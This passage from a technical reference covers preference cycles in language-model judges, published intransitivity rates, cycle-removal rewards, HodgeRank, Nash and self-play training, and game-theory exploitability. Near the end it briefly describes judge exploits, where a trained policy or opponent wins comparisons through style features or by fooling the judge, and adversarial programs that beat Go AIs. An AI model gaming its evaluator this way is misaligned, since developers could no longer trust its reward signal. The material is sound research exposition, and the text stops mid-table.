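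This test checks whether preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, so an imbalance between the two directions does not prove a real cycle. The ratio of cycles in one direction to cycles in the other equals the product of the three odds around the circle, which is 1 only when the log-odds add up as the model requires. A real cycle always makes this product larger than 1 in the direction of the cycle, but preferences without a cycle can do the same. The poems produce cycles in 25 percent of round robins, as often as coin tosses would, and 19 out of 20 of those cycles run in the same direction (X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X) even though X is preferred to both sonnets. A judge with a strict order who errs 20 percent of the time on every pair also produces four times as many cycles in one direction as in the other.

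Equal directions are thus evidence against a real cycle, while unequal ones call for another check, which is whether the majority preferences in the three pairs actually run in a circle. More votes per pair make this clear. If a majority of nine votes decides each match, the share of round robins with a cycle falls from 17.8 to 3.5 percent for A, B and C, and rises from 33 to 63 percent for E, F and G. (The directions should be counted in single verdicts, since majority votes no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model even if the single verdicts do.)

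The repeated verdicts must also be able to differ. A judge set to give its most likely output will repeat an accidental cycle as consistently as a real one, so the developer should vary the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions.

Pokharel and colleagues show why counting cycles can't replace repeating the comparisons. A judge that follows a new random ranking in each run never produces a cycle, yet its rankings are worthless. When they had three language models set priorities for housing and emergency care, Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent from one run to the next.

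### Reading the published rates

Published rates of intransitive preferences in language-model judges run from under 1 percent to 68 percent, largely because researchers count different things. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to compare other models' answers to AlpacaEval prompts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles among three answers. Liu and colleagues looked for cycles in groups of four, and Yu and colleagues in groups of seven.

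| study | what it counts | treatment of ties | measured rate, percent | coin tosses, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | triples that break transitivity | win probabilities from 0.475 to 0.525 are ties | 4.0–8.5 (GPT-4-Turbo), 20.9–22.9 (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | 52 |
| Xu and colleagues, without the tie range | the same | almost no ties | 0.25–2.9 and 0.25–2.0 | 25 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | cycles among triples it can test | – | 4.7 (GPT-4o) to 15.3 (Gemini-2.5) | 33 or more |
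| Liu and colleagues | groups of four with a cycle | a tie is no result | 5–9 (recent judges) | 62.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | answers caught in cycles, in groups of seven | verdicts that depend on order link both ways | 68 (Qwen2.5-Max) | 96 |

The coin-toss rate of 52 percent assumes that wins, ties and losses are equally likely. Three matches can then end in 27 ways, of which 14 break transitivity and only two are cycles of three wins. *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out triples in which one answer has won both of the first two matches, which raises the share of cycles among the rest.

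Almost all of the violations behind GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21 to 23 percent involve ties, so the figure's resemblance to coin tossing is accidental. Counting a range of probabilities as ties can make a consistent judge look intransitive. Suppose a Bradley-Terry judge prefers E to F and F to G with probability 0.52 each. It then prefers E to G with probability 0.54. Xu and colleagues would record two ties and a win, which violates transitivity, even though the judge is consistent and chance plays no part.

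Ties were common with GPT-3.5-Turbo because it often chose by position. For more than 96 percent of prompts, at least one of its three verdicts flipped when the answers were swapped, and averaging the two orders gave a probability near one half. If probabilities near one half no longer count as ties, its intransitivity rate falls to 2 percent or less. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, then determine the verdicts and produce a transitive order. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low intransitivity rate doesn't show that a judge is good.

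GPT-4-Turbo's violations also look mostly like chance. They were most common when the three models were close in quality, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For one such triple, Xu and colleagues separated out the prompts on which swapping the order of the answers left all three verdicts unchanged. The judge violated transitivity on only one of these 217 prompts, compared with 67 of the other 588. They conclude that order bias isn't the only cause and that the judge's own criteria can be circular, but in this experiment only one prompt supports that conclusion.

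When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning before judging these models, its verdicts depended less on the order of the answers, but transitivity violations rose from 8.4 to 19 percent of prompts, or from 2.9 to 5.8 percent without the tie range. Developers whose judges reason first therefore can't assume that a judge that is more consistent on single pairs will also be consistent across pairs.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts for each pair of 20 models. One cycle appeared when they made a single call per comparison, in random order, instead of four. It disappeared with four calls, as a cycle caused by chance errors would.

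The model rankings still depended on which model served as the fixed opponent. Only 20 percent of the models kept the same place with all 20 possible opponents. GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72 percent of the time. Deviations like this can reorder close competitors without any cycle, as the poems showed, and sampling error will account for some of the reordering.

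### What the rate in groups of four implies

Liu and colleagues tested judges on groups of one good answer and three worse ones. Recent judges produced a cycle in 5 to 9 percent of these groups, far below the 41 percent for a single round robin between A, B, C and D. Cycles may be more common in training, where all the answers come from one policy and are closer in quality.

The judges make many more mistakes than their cycles suggest. In an earlier version of the paper, *Taming the Judge*, one judge picked the better of two answers 85.7 percent of the time and produced cycles in 6.7 percent of groups. If its 14.3 percent error rate had applied independently to each pair, about 34 percent of groups would have contained a cycle. An independent error rate of about 2 percent would have produced the observed 6.7 percent.

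Some of the gap comes from ties, which count as mistakes but can't close a cycle. The rest suggests that most of the judge's mistakes are consistent with a single ranking, and looking for cycles can't reveal such mistakes. For example, the judge may place the same bad answer above all the others.

*Taming the Judge* also reports that instructions that made the judge more accurate led to more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98 across four sets of instructions. Liu and colleagues call this a dilemma between accuracy and consistency. Ties offer a simpler explanation, because a cautious tie counts as a wrong answer and also removes a result that might have closed a cycle. The set that told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was in doubt had both the lowest accuracy (76.8 percent) and the fewest cycles (2.3 percent).

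### Deleting the results that close cycles

Liu and colleagues call their method Topological Consensus Rewards. It turns the judge's verdicts into rewards as follows.

1. The judge compares all pairs in the group. The program draws an arrow from each winner to the loser, and no arrow for a tie.
2. The program puts the answers in order. An answer with no losses to the remaining answers goes to the front, and one with no wins over them goes to the back. If there is neither, the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses goes next.
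3. It deletes every arrow that points from a later answer to an earlier one. No cycle can survive this.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which GRPO converts into advantages.

The aim is to delete as few results as possible. Finding the smallest set is very slow for large groups, so the program uses this quick procedure, which usually comes close. *Taming the Judge* notes that a program can search exhaustively for the best solution in groups of up to ten.

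The method works well when a single upset has disturbed a clear order. In the round robin where D beats A and the stronger answer wins every other match, A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so win rates give A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1. D's win over A is the only single result whose deletion breaks all the cycles. Without it, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, −1 and −2, which become advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. These restore the true order and are close to the advantages that the exact win rates would give.

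But the most common errors don't create a cycle. B beats A three times as often as D does, and if B's win is the only upset, the results give the order B, A, C, D, which the method accepts.

Deleting results to break cycles also produces a ranking when the results don't support one. If E, F and G form a cycle, each has one win and one loss, so their win rates are equal and GRPO makes no update when win rates are the rewards. Deleting any one of the three results breaks the cycle, and nothing in the results favours one deletion over another. If the program deletes G's win over E, the rewards for E, F and G are 1, 0 and −1, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The policy then receives a full-sized push towards E because of how the program breaks ties.

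### Splitting results into a ranking and a circulation

HodgeRank, a method from 2011, keeps all the results and separates the part that a ranking can explain from the cyclic part, called circulation. Suppose the judge prefers E to F 80 percent of the time, F to G 70 percent and G to E 60 percent. Subtracting each loser's share from the winner's gives margins of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If these margins were differences between ranking scores, they would add up to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. They add up to 1.2, so HodgeRank assigns a third of this, 0.4, to each match as circulation.

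| | margin | circular part | ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| E over F | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| F over G | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| G over E | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The ranking part gives F and G equal scores and places E 0.2 above them. It accounts for only 14 percent of the total squared margin, and the circulation accounts for the other 86 percent. A developer can see from this split that a ranking describes these preferences badly, which a list of rewards would not show.

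In a full round robin, HodgeRank's score for an answer is the sum of its margins divided by the number of answers. If each match counts as +1, 0 or −1, the sum is wins minus losses. GRPO's normalisation removes the constant divisor, so HodgeRank gives the same advantages as a plain win rate that counts a tie as half a win.

Liu and colleagues trained policies with several rewards and tested them on Arena-Hard. The policy trained on the plain win rate scored 51.6, the one trained on HodgeRank 52.5, and the one trained on deletion 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 1 point. The first two rewards can differ only in how they treat ties, so most of the 0.9-point gap between their scores is probably luck. Deletion's 1.3-point lead over the win rate isn't much larger.

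Other comparisons make a small benefit more likely. In *Taming the Judge*, deletion beat the win rate with each of four sets of judging instructions, with three different judges, and in groups of four, five, six and seven answers. In one experiment, the smallest deletion scored 52.7, choosing the deleted result at random scored 51.6, and the win rate scored 51.2. Reversing results at random instead of deleting them scored 51.0. However, these scores are the best each method reached at any point in two training runs, and picking the best of many scores makes every comparison depend more on luck.

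If deletion helps by removing cycles, it should help most when cycles are most common, but the results for the four sets of instructions don't fit that pattern. The gain was 0.6 points both when 2.3 percent of groups had cycles and when 6.7 percent did. The other two sets, with cycles in 5.7 and 6.3 percent of groups, gained 1.1 and 1.5 points. In groups without a cycle, deletion changes nothing and the rewards match the win rate, again apart from ties.

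### Cleaning the judge's training data

Yu and colleagues remove contradictions earlier, from the judge's training data. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare 14 models' answers to the same questions. Where answers formed a cycle, they ranked those answers by wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with that ranking. They then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on the remaining data, about 80 percent of the original.

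The measure of success is the share of answers that are part of a cycle, which is far more sensitive than the share of cyclic triples. If seven answers have a strict order except that the worst beats the best, all seven are part of a cycle, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. The share of answers in cycles was 64.3 percent for the judge trained on all the data and 50.5 percent for the judge trained on the cleaned data. Removing a fifth of the data at random made little difference, so the improvement depends on which data is removed.

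Agreement with human readers rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent, a difference that could be sampling error on a test of about 650 questions. Training the judge on verdicts that fit a ranking made its own verdicts fit a ranking more often, but barely improved its ability to choose the answers people prefer. Human annotators agreed with each other on only 65.7 percent of these questions, so some of the discarded verdicts may have reflected reasonable differences of taste.

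### Does deletion remove noise or preferences?

Liu and colleagues justify deleting verdicts with a model in which the answers have one true order and each verdict is equally likely to be wrong. In this model, a wrong verdict between two answers far apart in the order closes more cycles than a correct verdict does, so the verdicts that close cycles are disproportionately wrong. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85 percent of the verdicts their procedure deleted were wrong, compared with 20 percent of all verdicts.

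The simulations show that the procedure finds errors if all cycles come from errors, but whether they do is disputed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that answers may excel in different ways, that preferences may then be truly circular, and that their method could discard valid preferences.

Chawla and colleagues have the strongest evidence that cycles are not only noise. They had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, repeating each comparison with four wordings and in both orders. They then measured how far the results fell short of strong transitivity, and compared that shortfall with what a single ranking with random errors would produce. In nearly every case, the single ranking failed to explain the shortfall. It still failed when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so order bias can't be the whole explanation.

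In one example of a real preference cycle, a model was asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman over the athlete.

Their test doesn't show how common such cycles are, however. The poems would also fail it, because they break strong transitivity without forming a cycle. Chawla and colleagues refute the assumption that a single strength for each answer, plus random error, explains the verdicts. A judge can violate this assumption and still have a clear order of preference.

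Their own explanation, a mixture of several rankings, often predicted new verdicts better than a single ranking. On jokes, the task closest to creative writing, five of the seven models needed more than one ranking. But one model also needed nearly five rankings to explain its verdicts on which of two American cities has more people. Only one ranking of cities by population is correct, so the extra rankings must describe systematic confusion and not rival values. A cycle can therefore be repeatable and still be a mistake, and we can't detect the mistake by checking the direction of cycles or collecting more votes.

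The effect on training depends on which answers the cycles involve. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are especially common when alternatives are nearly equal, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least for recovering the right ranking. If so, deleting comparisons to break cycles mostly settles the order of answers that hardly differ. That would be harmless in a league table, but GRPO can turn that order into a full-sized update.

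When a cycle may be due to chance, judging the same answers again is a better use of computation than deleting verdicts to break the cycle. If the cycle disappears, the new verdicts provide evidence about the ranking, whereas deletion would have been a guess. If it persists through more votes, swapped orders and new wording, the judge has no consistent ranking of those answers, and equal rewards describe its preferences better than any imposed order.

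## What training does when preferences run in circles

If a cycle survives all of these checks, the developer can't detect it from the rewards. Training keeps raising the probability of whichever answer is currently winning, so the policy shifts from one answer to the next around the cycle.

### Three answers that chase each other

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of three styles, called Rock, Paper and Scissors. The judge prefers Paper to Rock, Scissors to Paper and Rock to Scissors, each with probability 0.9. The policy starts with 60 percent Rock and 20 percent each of Paper and Scissors, and the judge compares its answers with one another.

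Against this mixture, Paper wins 66 percent of its matches, Rock 50 percent and Scissors 34 percent, so training makes Paper more common. But the more Paper there is, the better Scissors does, and once Scissors is common, Rock starts winning again. Under the update rule used earlier for the three poems, the relative growth rates are

Rock: 0.4 × (share of Scissors − share of Paper)

Paper: 0.4 × (share of Rock − share of Scissors)

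Scissors: 0.4 × (share of Paper − share of Rock)

These rates add up to zero, so the product of the three shares stays at its starting value of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The even mixture has a product of 0.037, so the policy can never reach it. Each style's share swings between about 13 and 60 percent for as long as training lasts.

The table shows the policy at four moments, each a third of a circuit after the one before.

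| moment | Rock | Paper | Scissors | win rate against itself | win rate against the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% | – |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 56.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 56.4% |

When preferences are circular, even a win rate against an older policy does not prove progress. A developer who released these four policies in turn could truthfully report that each new one beat the one before it, even though the fourth is identical to the first.

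Real training moves in separate steps, which makes each circle slightly wider than the last. Suppose each step multiplies a style's share by e^(0.1 × win rate) and then rescales the shares to add up to one. A policy near the even mixture takes about 270 steps to complete a circle and ends up about 7.5 percent further from that mixture. The circles keep widening until the policy writes almost entirely in one style at a time.

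At that point a real policy may stop changing. If Scissors has fallen to one answer in a million while Paper dominates, a group of eight answers will contain Scissors about once in 125,000 prompts. Training would appear to have converged on Paper, even though Scissors beats Paper nine times in ten.

Other update rules circle too. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied two players who learn against each other in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that if the equilibrium uses every option, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to their starting point again and again under a wide family of learning rules. The proof is for continuous time, like the growth rates above.

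### How beatable a policy is

Since the win rate against itself is always one half, we need a different measure. *Policy exploitability* is how far above one half the best possible opponent's win rate lies:

exploitability of π = (highest win rate of any opponent against π) − 1/2

A policy that writes only Rock loses to Paper 90 percent of the time, so its exploitability is 0.4. The even mixture has an exploitability of 0, because every style wins exactly half its matches against it. The starting policy in the table has an exploitability of 0.16, and over a full circuit exploitability moves between about 0.08 and 0.17 without a lasting decline.

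Each style's share averages one third over a full circuit, even though the shares are uneven at any single moment. Paper's share ends the circuit where it started, so its growth rate must have averaged zero. That rate depends on the gap between Rock's and Scissors' shares, so those two shares must have had the same average. The same argument applies to the other pairs.

If a developer saved every checkpoint and picked one at random for each new answer, the resulting policy would have an exploitability of 0, but the latest checkpoint alone would still be beatable. Much of the theory in this area concerns that difference.

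### The mixture that no opponent beats

A *von Neumann winner* is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time, so its exploitability is zero. Unlike a Condorcet winner, it always exists, because it may be a mixture of answers. When there is a Condorcet winner, the two are the same, so for the three poems the von Neumann winner writes only X, however many bad sonnets are in the pool.

Duplicates don't affect how a von Neumann winner weights the styles either. Suppose an exact copy of Scissors joins the group. In a round robin among the four, Rock's win rate rises to 0.63 and Paper's falls to 0.37, although neither has changed. A von Neumann winner still gives each style a third and splits the Scissors share between the copies. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved more generally that adding a redundant player leaves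 the underlying structure of the game unchanged.

The mixture can look strange when the preferences in the cycle differ in strength. In the example used for HodgeRank, the judge preferred E to F 80 percent of the time, F to G 70 percent and G to E 60 percent. E has the highest win rate against the other two, but the von Neumann winner produces E a third of the time, F a sixth and G half. G gets the largest share because it beats E, even though its average win rate is no higher than F's.

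Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a mixture of answers represents a divided public better than a single answer. They describe three groups whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, at 31.3 percent, a policy trained on fitted scores always gives the same answer, and a small shift in the groups' sizes switches it to a different one. The von Neumann winner gives the three answers 34.3, 34.3 and 31.3 percent of the time, and these proportions change only slightly when the groups' sizes change.

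That is an argument about fairness more than quality. In the example of Condorcet's paradox, the three readers each have a different favourite. If the policy always writes E, one reader always gets their first choice, one their second and one their third. Mixing evenly produces the same number of first, second and third choices, but spreads them across the readers so that nobody always gets their third choice. The randomness may be a drawback for a single user who wants consistent answers.

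### Self-play guarantees only the average

The simplest way to pursue the von Neumann winner is to use the matchup reward described earlier in this reference. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), in which each answer's reward is its win rate against the policy's other answers.

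Finding an equilibrium normally requires training two players against each other. Swamy and colleagues show that one player is enough here. If two copies start out identical and use the same update rule, they face the same opponent, so they make the same update and remain identical.

They prove that the average of all the policies in the run converges to the von Neumann winner. The speed depends on the learning rule's *regret*, or how much better the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight. If one option clearly beats all the others, the average converges faster, so self-play loses little when preferences contain no cycle. The proof doesn't cover the last policy, so they suggest a different learning rule for that, optimistic mirror descent.

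In an experiment with a simulated ant, the judge compared where two attempts ended on a plane. It preferred the one that was a certain angle ahead of the other or, if both went in the same direction, the one further from the centre. No direction is best under this rule. During training, the ant's final position moved in full circles, as the theory predicts for individual policies, while the average of those policies covered all directions.

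In a smaller test with three options and circular preferences, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while a method based on a reward model always ended up at a single option. Swamy and colleagues didn't test language models, but *REBEL* (2024) shows how to apply the same reward to a language model's answers.

Averaging policies is awkward for language models because it requires storing many large models and choosing among them for each answer. Most developers release one checkpoint, so they need a guarantee about the last policy.

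### How a penalty stops the circling

Munos and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by adding a penalty of strength τ to the game for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches as follows.

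1. It forms an opponent between the current policy and the reference, by multiplying powers of their probabilities: (current)^(1 − ητ) × (reference)^(ητ), rescaled to add up to one. Here η is the step size.
2. It works out each answer's win rate against that opponent.
3. It multiplies the opponent's probability for each answer by e^(η × win rate) and rescales again. The result is the next policy.

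In the Rock, Paper, Scissors example, suppose the reference is the even mixture, τ is 0.01 and the step size is still 0.1. A policy near the centre then ends each circuit about 18 percent closer to the centre, instead of 7.5 percent further away. Even a slight pull towards a fixed point is enough to turn the outward spiral inward.

The drawback is that the equilibrium moves. Suppose the reference policy produces Rock 80 percent of the time and each of the other two 10 percent of the time. Its exploitability is then 0.28.

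| penalty τ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.6% | 42.6% | 15.8% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 33.4% | 35.0% | 31.6% | 0.007 |

A weak penalty gives a less exploitable policy but takes longer to converge. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the last policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.1 after 8,000 steps when τ is 0.1 and after 800,000 when τ is 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and actual runs may converge much sooner.

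Later work obtains similar results with other opponents. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) trains against the current policy, keeps the penalty, and proves that the last policy converges at a rate proportional to 1/T. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the last policy converges for a related method if the step size is chosen carefully.

These proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate probability for each answer. In a neural network, raising the probability of one answer changes many others, so the proofs do not apply directly.

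The version of Nash-MD for neural networks draws one answer from the policy and one from a mixture of the policy and the reference. Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models with different mixtures and used a large Google model to compare their summaries. When the mixture was mostly the policy itself, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference, the resulting policy beat all the others, including the one trained by pure self-play, which it beat in 59 percent of comparisons.

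The policy trained only against the reference did worse than the self-play policy, even against the reference itself. It won 94 percent of those comparisons, while the self-play policy won 98 percent, probably because a policy learns very little from an opponent that loses nearly every match.

Averaging had mixed results. Two runs used a moving average of past parameters as the opponent. The averaged policy won 66 percent of comparisons with the last policy in one run and 48 percent in the other.

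Three of the trained policies also formed a cycle. One of the averaged policies beat the one trained on a conventional reward model, which beat the self-play policy, which beat the averaged policy. In each matchup, the winner took only about 51 percent of the comparisons, so the cycle may well be chance. The experiment shows that mixed opponents can help, but not that they helped by dampening cycles.

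### Letting one policy answer the other

In the games so far, both players choose at the same time, but in a Stackelberg game one player moves first and the other responds. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) trains a Leader that answers the prompt and a Follower that sees the Leader's answer and tries to write one the judge prefers. One model plays both parts, and when it is the Follower it is told to improve the previous answer.

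In each training step, the model writes both answers, the judge compares them, and the update makes each role more likely to win. The Follower learns faster than the Leader (five times faster in the main experiment) so that the Leader faces nearly the best reply.

This means that, without a penalty, the Leader can always do as well with a single answer as with a mix. In the uneven cycle of E, F and G, it should write E, because the Follower's best response, G, wins only 60 percent of the time. If the Leader wrote F, the Follower would answer with E and win 80 percent of the time, and if it wrote G, the Follower would answer with F and win 70 percent. In the even cycle, the Leader has no good choice, because the Follower can beat any style 90 percent of the time.

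The benefit comes when users can ask again. If three kinds of user each have a different favourite among the three answers, two draws from the even mixture include a given user's favourite 56 percent of the time, and three draws include it 70 percent of the time. A Leader's answer followed by one reply from the Follower includes it 67 percent of the time. A second reply supplies the remaining answer, so every user sees their favourite within three answers.

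The game has a unique solution when each role has a penalty. But the convergence guarantee for Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm, like SPO's, covers only the average over training.

In their tests on a model with half a billion parameters, the judge was the same preference model used in training. The Leader tied with a policy trained by Nash-MD, at 50.3 percent, and the Follower's revised answers beat the Nash-MD policy 59.4 percent of the time. The Follower's extra attempt alone doesn't explain its lead, because when the Nash-MD policy got the same instruction to improve its own answers, the judge preferred the new version only 49.3 percent of the time.

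A different judge graded the results for a larger model with 8 billion parameters. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.8 percent to 35.0 percent for the Leader and 44.6 percent for the Follower. On a test of whether answers obey checkable instructions, the Leader improved from 67.5 to 71.7 percent, but the Follower, which gives the second answer, fell to 61.9 percent despite its higher win rate.

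### What happened in games

Game researchers encountered these problems years before language-model developers did. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, the same kind of split as HodgeRank's. In the transitive part, each player has a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings decides the result. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some players balance its losses to others.

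Self-play works well on the transitive part, because a player that beats its latest version also beats the earlier ones. On the cyclic part, a player can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces between several battlefields and every plan has a counter-plan.

Two methods kept a growing population of players instead of a single one. In the first, each new player trained against an equilibrium mixture of the existing population. In the second, players trained to exploit the opponents they could already beat, which produced more varied specialists. Both greatly outperformed self-play, and the second did best.

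AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, used a similar idea on a much larger scale. Its league contained past versions of the main players, as well as specialists, called exploiters, that trained to find weaknesses in them. An exploiter is meant to supply the missing counter-strategy, as Scissors would for a policy stuck on Paper, so it doesn't have to be a good all-round player.

Without such opponents, Go programs reached superhuman strength through self-play but remained exploitable. Researchers trained specialised opponents against these programs, and the specialists won most of their games even though they were otherwise poor players. Later defences, including training on such attacks, helped against the known ones, but newly trained opponents could still beat the programs. A program can therefore rank far above every human and still be highly exploitable.

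Evidence also suggests that cycles matter less among the strongest players. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that in many games, beginners lose to everyone and the best players beat nearly everyone, while players of middling skill have many styles that beat each other in circles. If so, a policy that gets good enough would leave most cycles behind. This may not happen when a judge's taste decides the winner, rather than fixed rules like those of Go or StarCraft.

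### Keeping the circular part in the reward

Some recent methods model the cycles directly. The General Preference Model gives each answer several pairs of numbers (u, v) and adds up terms of the form u_i·v_j − v_i·u_j to get the log-odds that answer i beats answer j. With one pair, this is the two-number model that Bertrand and colleagues proposed for games, which can represent Rock, Paper, Scissors.

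*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) uses this model with three pairs of numbers to compute rewards. For each pair, the program averages an answer's score against the other seven in its group and normalises the result as GRPO does. It then combines the three results into one advantage, with weights that depend on the prompt. Normalising each pair separately prevents any one of them, such as one that mostly tracks length, from dominating the update.

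A controller also monitors how much each pair contributes to the variation between answers. If one pair begins to dominate, the controller reduces that pair's weight and increases the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

When used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.9 percent for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. The answers were also shorter, and results on other benchmarks also favored the method. However, the ability to represent cycles explains little of this large gain.

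| reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | 41.9 |
| one pair of numbers | 44.2 |
| two pairs | 51.9 |
| three pairs | 56.5 |
| three pairs, normalised together | 52.3 |

One pair is enough to represent a cycle, but it added only 2.3 points. The other 12.3 points came with further pairs, which let the reward track several qualities at once. The method still gives each answer a single advantage, based on the current group. In an even mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors, all the advantages would average zero. In an uneven mixture, they would push the policy round the circle, and only the penalty would slow it down.

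Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that the General Preference Model cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. With one pair of coordinates, each answer is a point on a circle and beats the answers within half a turn on one side. Rock, Paper and Scissors are a third of a turn apart, so no half-circle contains all three and no fourth answer can beat them all. More pairs help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of pairs, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an overall winner.

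Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves this by adding an ordinary score:

log-odds of i against j = (score of i − score of j) + circular part

An answer with a large enough score ranks above every answer in a cycle. In tests with artificial preferences that contained both a cycle and a clear winner, the hybrid learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

On RewardBench 2, where a judge must pick the best of four answers, the differences were small. With a 2-billion-parameter judge, Bradley-Terry averaged 55.9 percent, the General Preference Model 56.4 and the hybrid 57.6. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 70.1, 70.1 and 71.0. Removing single components from the larger hybrid changed its average by −1.0 to +0.6 points, so its 0.9-point lead may not be meaningful.

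Huang and colleagues then trained policies with the hybrid, introducing the circular part gradually. In round t, the ranking part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the circular part has weight 1 − 1/√t. The guarantee again covers only the average policy. With the smaller judge, the policy scored 46.8 percent on Arena-Hard after three rounds, compared with 40.9 for a policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores and 42.1 for one trained on the General Preference Model, both using a standard self-play method.

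The schedule gives the circular part a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ranking part's weight never falls below 1.58. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained this way scored 1.75 points higher than one trained with both parts at full weight throughout. The best policy thus came from a model that can represent cycles, with the circular part weighted far below the ranking part.

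### Are real cycles too rare to matter?

The argument against methods built for cyclic preferences is that recent judges produce few cycles, and chance probably explains many of those. When there is a clear winner, choosing by plain win rate usually gives the same result as choosing the von Neumann winner. Better handling of several qualities or more varied opponents can explain most of the gains reported for the newer methods, without cycles.

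However, the measured rates describe answers from existing models, and training changes which answers appear. The example could include a fourth, weak style that loses to each of Rock, Paper and Scissors 95 percent of the time. If the policy writes the weak style 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, only 2 percent of groups of four answers contain all three members of the cycle. Training soon removes the weak style. If the other three are then equally common, 44 percent of groups contain the whole cycle, although the judge hasn't changed.

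The same should happen whenever a ranking explains most of the differences between answers at first. Training removes those differences by discarding low-ranked answers, which leaves the circular preferences. Cycles would then be rare early in training and matter most near the end, when the policy's answers are all about equally good.

Sampled answers can also hide a cycle. As Balduzzi and colleagues note, a player that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members haven't appeared yet. If a policy has only written Rock and Paper, Rock seems dominated because Scissors, which it would beat, hasn't been sampled. The Go programs had played enormous numbers of games against themselves without learning to counter the strategies that later beat them.

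This reply is plausible, but the language-model experiments don't test it. They compare trained policies with each other or with a fixed opponent, and a policy can do well in both comparisons while remaining highly exploitable. RewardBench 2 can't settle it either, because its questions have right answers, so representing a real cycle wouldn't improve a judge's score.

To test exploitability directly, researchers could freeze the finished policy, train a new opponent solely to beat it under the same judge, and report the opponent's win rate, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. People would also have to read the winning answers, since the opponent may have found a way to fool the judge rather than a style that genuinely beats the policy's.

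Until someone runs such tests, simple precautions are easier to justify than elaborate ones. Standard GRPO already includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and in the worked example a weak penalty was enough to stop the circling. Saving a few old checkpoints and comparing the new policy with all of them, not just the latest, would have shown that the fourth release in the table only ties with the first. A full league with its own exploiters takes far more compute, and its benefit for language models is still a guess.

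## Why style can beat quality, and what corrects it

A *judge exploit* is a feature of answers that wins comparisons without improving quality. An opponent trained only to beat a finished policy might win by using one. Judge exploits are a different problem from policy exploitability. If a judge always picked the longer answer, its preferences would be transitive. A policy that always wrote the longest possible answer would then have an exploitability of zero, even though its answers would be too long to be useful.

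### Four answers with a style bonus

Suppose four answers to a prompt are close in quality, and two of them end with a confident summary that adds nothing. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, but a summary raises an answer's log-strength by 0.5.

| answer | quality | style bonus | log-strength for this judge | win rate | advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.517 | +0.45 |
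| Q | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.450 | −1.34 |
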